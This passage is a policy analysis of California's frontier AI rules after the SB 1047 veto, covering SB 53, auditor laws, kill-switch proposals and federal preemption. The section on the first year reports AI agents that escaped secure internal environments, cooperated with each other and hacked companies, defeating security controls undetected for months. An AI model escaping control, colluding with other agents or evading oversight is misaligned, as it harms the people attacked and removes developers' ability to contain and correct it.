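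Newsom's criticism is stronger on the models the bill left out. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". For example, a model trained only on biological data might help someone design a pathogen but cost far less than $100 million to train, so its developer would have had no duties under SB 1047. Bengio's side can reply that this is a reason to add a second law, since the veto left both small and large models unregulated. Newsom also warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he did not explain how to regulate cheap models without burdening the startups and universities that build them.

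A supporter could add that the most expensive general models often develop a new ability first, so testing them would give the state some warning before cheaper models caught up. But this would give no protection if a specialized model developed the ability first.

Newsom also feared that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence for this, and it is odd to leave people less protected so that they do not overestimate their protection. But some of the bill's supporters had invited the criticism. Bengio compared AI with medicines and aircraft, and a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the bill would make a regulator check each model before its release.

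Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model. For many harms, he is right to focus on how a model is used. Ranking job applicants needs different rules from correcting spelling, even if the same model does both. His position is close to Andrew Ng's argument for regulating uses of the technology rather than the technology itself.

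Judging risk by where a model is used works much less well for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon can ask a general chatbot at home, which no regulator would list as a high-risk environment. Once a company has published a model's weights, it may not know where the model is being used. Newsom also exaggerated the burden on basic functions. The duties applied to the model, not to each use separately, and a developer that had filed a statement for a covered model did not need to file a first-release statement for every derivative. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates a bill that included audits and a ban on unsafe releases, but it is closer to the text than Newsom's description.

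Finally, Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and were based on "empirical evidence and science". He did not mention that the final bill already required the Government Operations Agency to update both computing thresholds every year, starting by 2027, in line with technological developments and the scientific literature. His case would have been stronger if he had cited the cost thresholds, which only the legislature could change, except for inflation adjustments.

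### Reactions and the new advisers

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Those criticisms are compatible, since a law can burden the wrong models while missing ones it should cover. Wiener made a stronger point when he said he would have welcomed the governor's advice while the bill could still be changed, because the cost threshold had been in the text for months. His office again listed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's supporters and referred readers to the Fortune op-ed.

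Ng welcomed the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed it on the influence of a wealthy technology industry. According to Brice, Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding weeks, on matters such as election deepfakes and watermarks for AI-generated content. He could cite them against the charge that he was protecting the industry, but none of them put SB 1047's duties on the developers of the largest models.

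The same day, Newsom announced that Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would help California work out safeguards for generative AI. Chayes headed Berkeley's college of computing and data science. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

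## California's rules for frontier AI since the veto

The advisers Newsom named on the day of the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Li, the best-known academic critic of SB 1047, led the group with Chayes and Cuéllar, so she now had to help design an alternative.

### What Li's group recommended

The group mainly recommended more disclosure. Its members thought that companies revealed too little about how they acquire data, secure and test their models, and track the effects after release, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. They wanted more public reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting serious incidents to the government. They also wanted outsiders to evaluate models, with a legal "safe harbor" to protect researchers from lawsuits for testing a company's product. Their main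 recommendations did not include a shutdown requirement or new liability rules.

In her op-ed, Li had called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary without suggesting another. Her group considered training compute the most useful measure of cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures, such as the risks a model shows in testing and its actual effects. It was wary of thresholds based on the developer's size.

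Most of this fits what Li wrote in 2024. Publishing information puts little burden on small developers and doesn't require anyone to keep a model's weights private. The exception is outside evaluation, which her op-ed didn't mention and which brings her closer to Bengio's complaint about companies grading their own homework.

Legislators also used Bengio's work. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis of SB 53, Wiener's next bill, quoted the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio. They warned that rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared". This is more even-handed than Bengio's op-ed, and it suggests the compromise of making companies produce the evidence first.

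### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the California Legislature's summary, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and uses recognized standards. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report on the model and how it assessed the risks.

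SB 53 kept the written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute from SB 1047. It dropped the mandatory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also dropped the duty that most worried open-source developers, to consider how others might modify a model. Under SB 53, a company can publish a model's weights as long as it also publishes the required documents. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature, described California's requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of capabilities, risks and incidents.

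The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This addresses part of Bengio's argument about competition, since a company can no longer quietly drop a safety promise to keep up with a rival. But each company still writes its own promises, and the fine is small compared with the penalty under SB 1047, which would have been up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing.

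New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois then produced SB 315. OpenAI warned in 2024 about a patchwork of state laws, but its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, described the three states' approaches as "harmonized" and as building blocks for federal rules.

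### What the first year showed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

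SB 53 was poorly designed for cases where a developer loses control of a model but nobody is hurt. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis. But losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A hack that injures nobody might still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

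SB 1047 defined a safety incident more broadly. The bill's final text included a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The developer would have had 72 hours to report it. OpenAI could have disputed that the Hugging Face attack met that test, but the test did not require an injury. SB 1047 would also have required safeguards before a company used a model itself, and these incidents began inside the companies.

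In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53 by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026). They defend the law as a way to generate evidence while leaving companies to design their own precautions. They also conclude that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report and Cuéllar co-wrote both documents, so they are partly assessing their own idea. That makes their conclusion that the law is only a first step more persuasive.

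### Auditors and a "kill switch"

SB 1047 would have made developers hire auditors before California had any system for deciding who was qualified. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that start to build one, though neither requires frontier developers to submit to an audit. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It sets up a process for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

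Evaluators' independence will be hard to secure. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using computing credits that OpenAI paid for, and used $400,000 worth of tokens. An evaluator that needs expensive access to a company's models can easily come to depend on that company's goodwill.

On 18 September Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. It cites apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to set up the auditor system.

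Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- requiring large developers to host independent verifiers inside their labs;
- having verifiers check the safety documents that companies already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

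Critics of SB 1047 called its shutdown requirement a "kill switch", and Newsom's office used that term in the headline of its *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). In LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), CalMatters described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

### The November 2026 recommendations

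The agency consulted four experts. Jason Goldman had been a White House chief digital officer, and Alondra Nelson had run the White House science office under Biden. Gillian Hadfield teaches at Johns Hopkins and Rob Reich at Stanford, and both study how to govern new technology. Newsom released the recommendations in Washington on 18 November.

The rules would go further than SB 1047 in several respects. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards, and independent verifiers would test models throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Unlike SB 1047, the rules would also let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

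State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they could carry out such an order. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown.

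The proposals would also change who counts as a large developer. SB 53's revenue test misses a company that spends billions of investors' money on training but has few customers. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing, says in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that heavy spending on AI research and development would now qualify a company, whatever its revenue. The baseline standards might apply more widely, since Newsom's office says they apply to "all AI developers". If legislators take that literally, Li's worry about small companies and universities will matter more than it did under SB 1047, which exempted nearly all of them.

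| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developer chooses and runs tests; no release if risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes its methods and risk assessments | State sets minimum standards; outsiders test throughout development and use |
| Audits | Annual, by an auditor the developer hires | None required | Mandatory, by state-licensed verifiers; state might assign them |
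| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls; court may order it | No requirement | Developer must demonstrate the ability; state may order it in an emergency |
| Liability | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats, plus damages, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | State may order corrective action |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Extended to contractors and former employees |
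| Thresholds | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | High research spending also qualifies a company as large |

The proposals listed by Newsom's office and CalMatters include no separate rule for open-weight models. SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and legislators will have to decide whether to keep that limit. If they don't, a company that had published its weights could receive an order it could not obey.

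Almost all of this needs legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. Becerra has promised to act quickly and said, in nearly the same words Bengio used in 2024, that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Reich also used a comparison from the August 2024 letter that Bengio signed, saying that a lab's sandwiches get more oversight than its models, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

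Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the report excellent but pointed out that it left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. The experts suggested that the state might assign them, which would ease what METR's Rif Saurous described to the California Senate as "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. They also proposed a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, for which SB 53 had set up a planning consortium.

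A sharper objection concerns the shutdown power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from an industry blog on risk management, notes that officials would have to judge under pressure what counts as an "emergency". Shutting down a widely used model could also disrupt the hospitals and companies that rely on it. Clear criteria and rehearsals would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the first real emergency may look nothing like the rehearsal.

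Matthew Petti argues more broadly in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies. His claim about transparency doesn't fit California well, because SB 53 forces companies to publish things they could previously keep private. Concentration is the more plausible danger, because large companies can afford resident auditors more easily than smaller rivals can.

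### Attempts in Washington to override state laws

Bengio argued in 2024 that California had to act because Congress would not. Since then, Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. When Li's group published its report, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI rules in President Trump's spending package, according to Government Technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

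The most detailed attempt to override state laws on AI development came in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed doing so for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, and SB 53 requires none. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The choice would not have been obvious for someone with Bengio's concerns, because the draft offered stronger checks immediately in exchange for the states' freedom to add others.

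Other proposals would let states keep that freedom. On 19 November three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers to stop dangerous models, which one of them, Sara Jacobs, described as a floor that states could build on. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested each attempt to override state laws since December 2025, and argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase them. Congress can, however, so California's plans remain at risk if opinion there changes.

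### Did companies or open models leave?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that companies would leave California. The available figures show no exodus, but they are poor. In June 2025 the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. Newsom's order of September 2026 gives the same number, which may mean that the count had not changed or that his staff reused an old statistic. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. SB 53 is so much less demanding than SB 1047 that the fact that companies accepted it reveals little about how they would have responded to SB 1047.

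The prediction about open models is harder to judge. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. California is not to blame for this, because SB 1047 never took effect and SB 53 does not stop anyone from publishing weights. Meta, which fought SB 1047 over open source, has continued to release some open models, including Muse Glimmer.

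The Chinese lead exposes a weakness in Bengio's approach. SB 1047 would have applied to developers doing business in California, but a Chinese company can publish weights without having an office or a paying customer there. Even if the bill had made American companies more cautious about open releases, Californians could still have downloaded Chinese models.

### Misuse of open models

Bengio's warning that users can strip the safeguards from published weights has held up, and Hedlin writes that they can often do so easily. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. So if a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking ability, defenders may have about half a year before anyone can download an open model with a similar ability.

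The gravest harms that SB 1047 was written for have not happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from autumn 2026, treats such an attack as a credible future danger. The bioweapon attempts in Newsom's order are closer to what Bengio feared, though the order does not specify whether the people involved used open models. The attack on Hugging Face, which did the most to change the politics in California, came from a closed model that its developer was still testing.

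Bengio's position on open weights has become more qualified in tone since his op-ed. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, says open models benefit research and developers with few resources. It also repeats the op-ed's warnings that release is irreversible and that safeguards can be removed.
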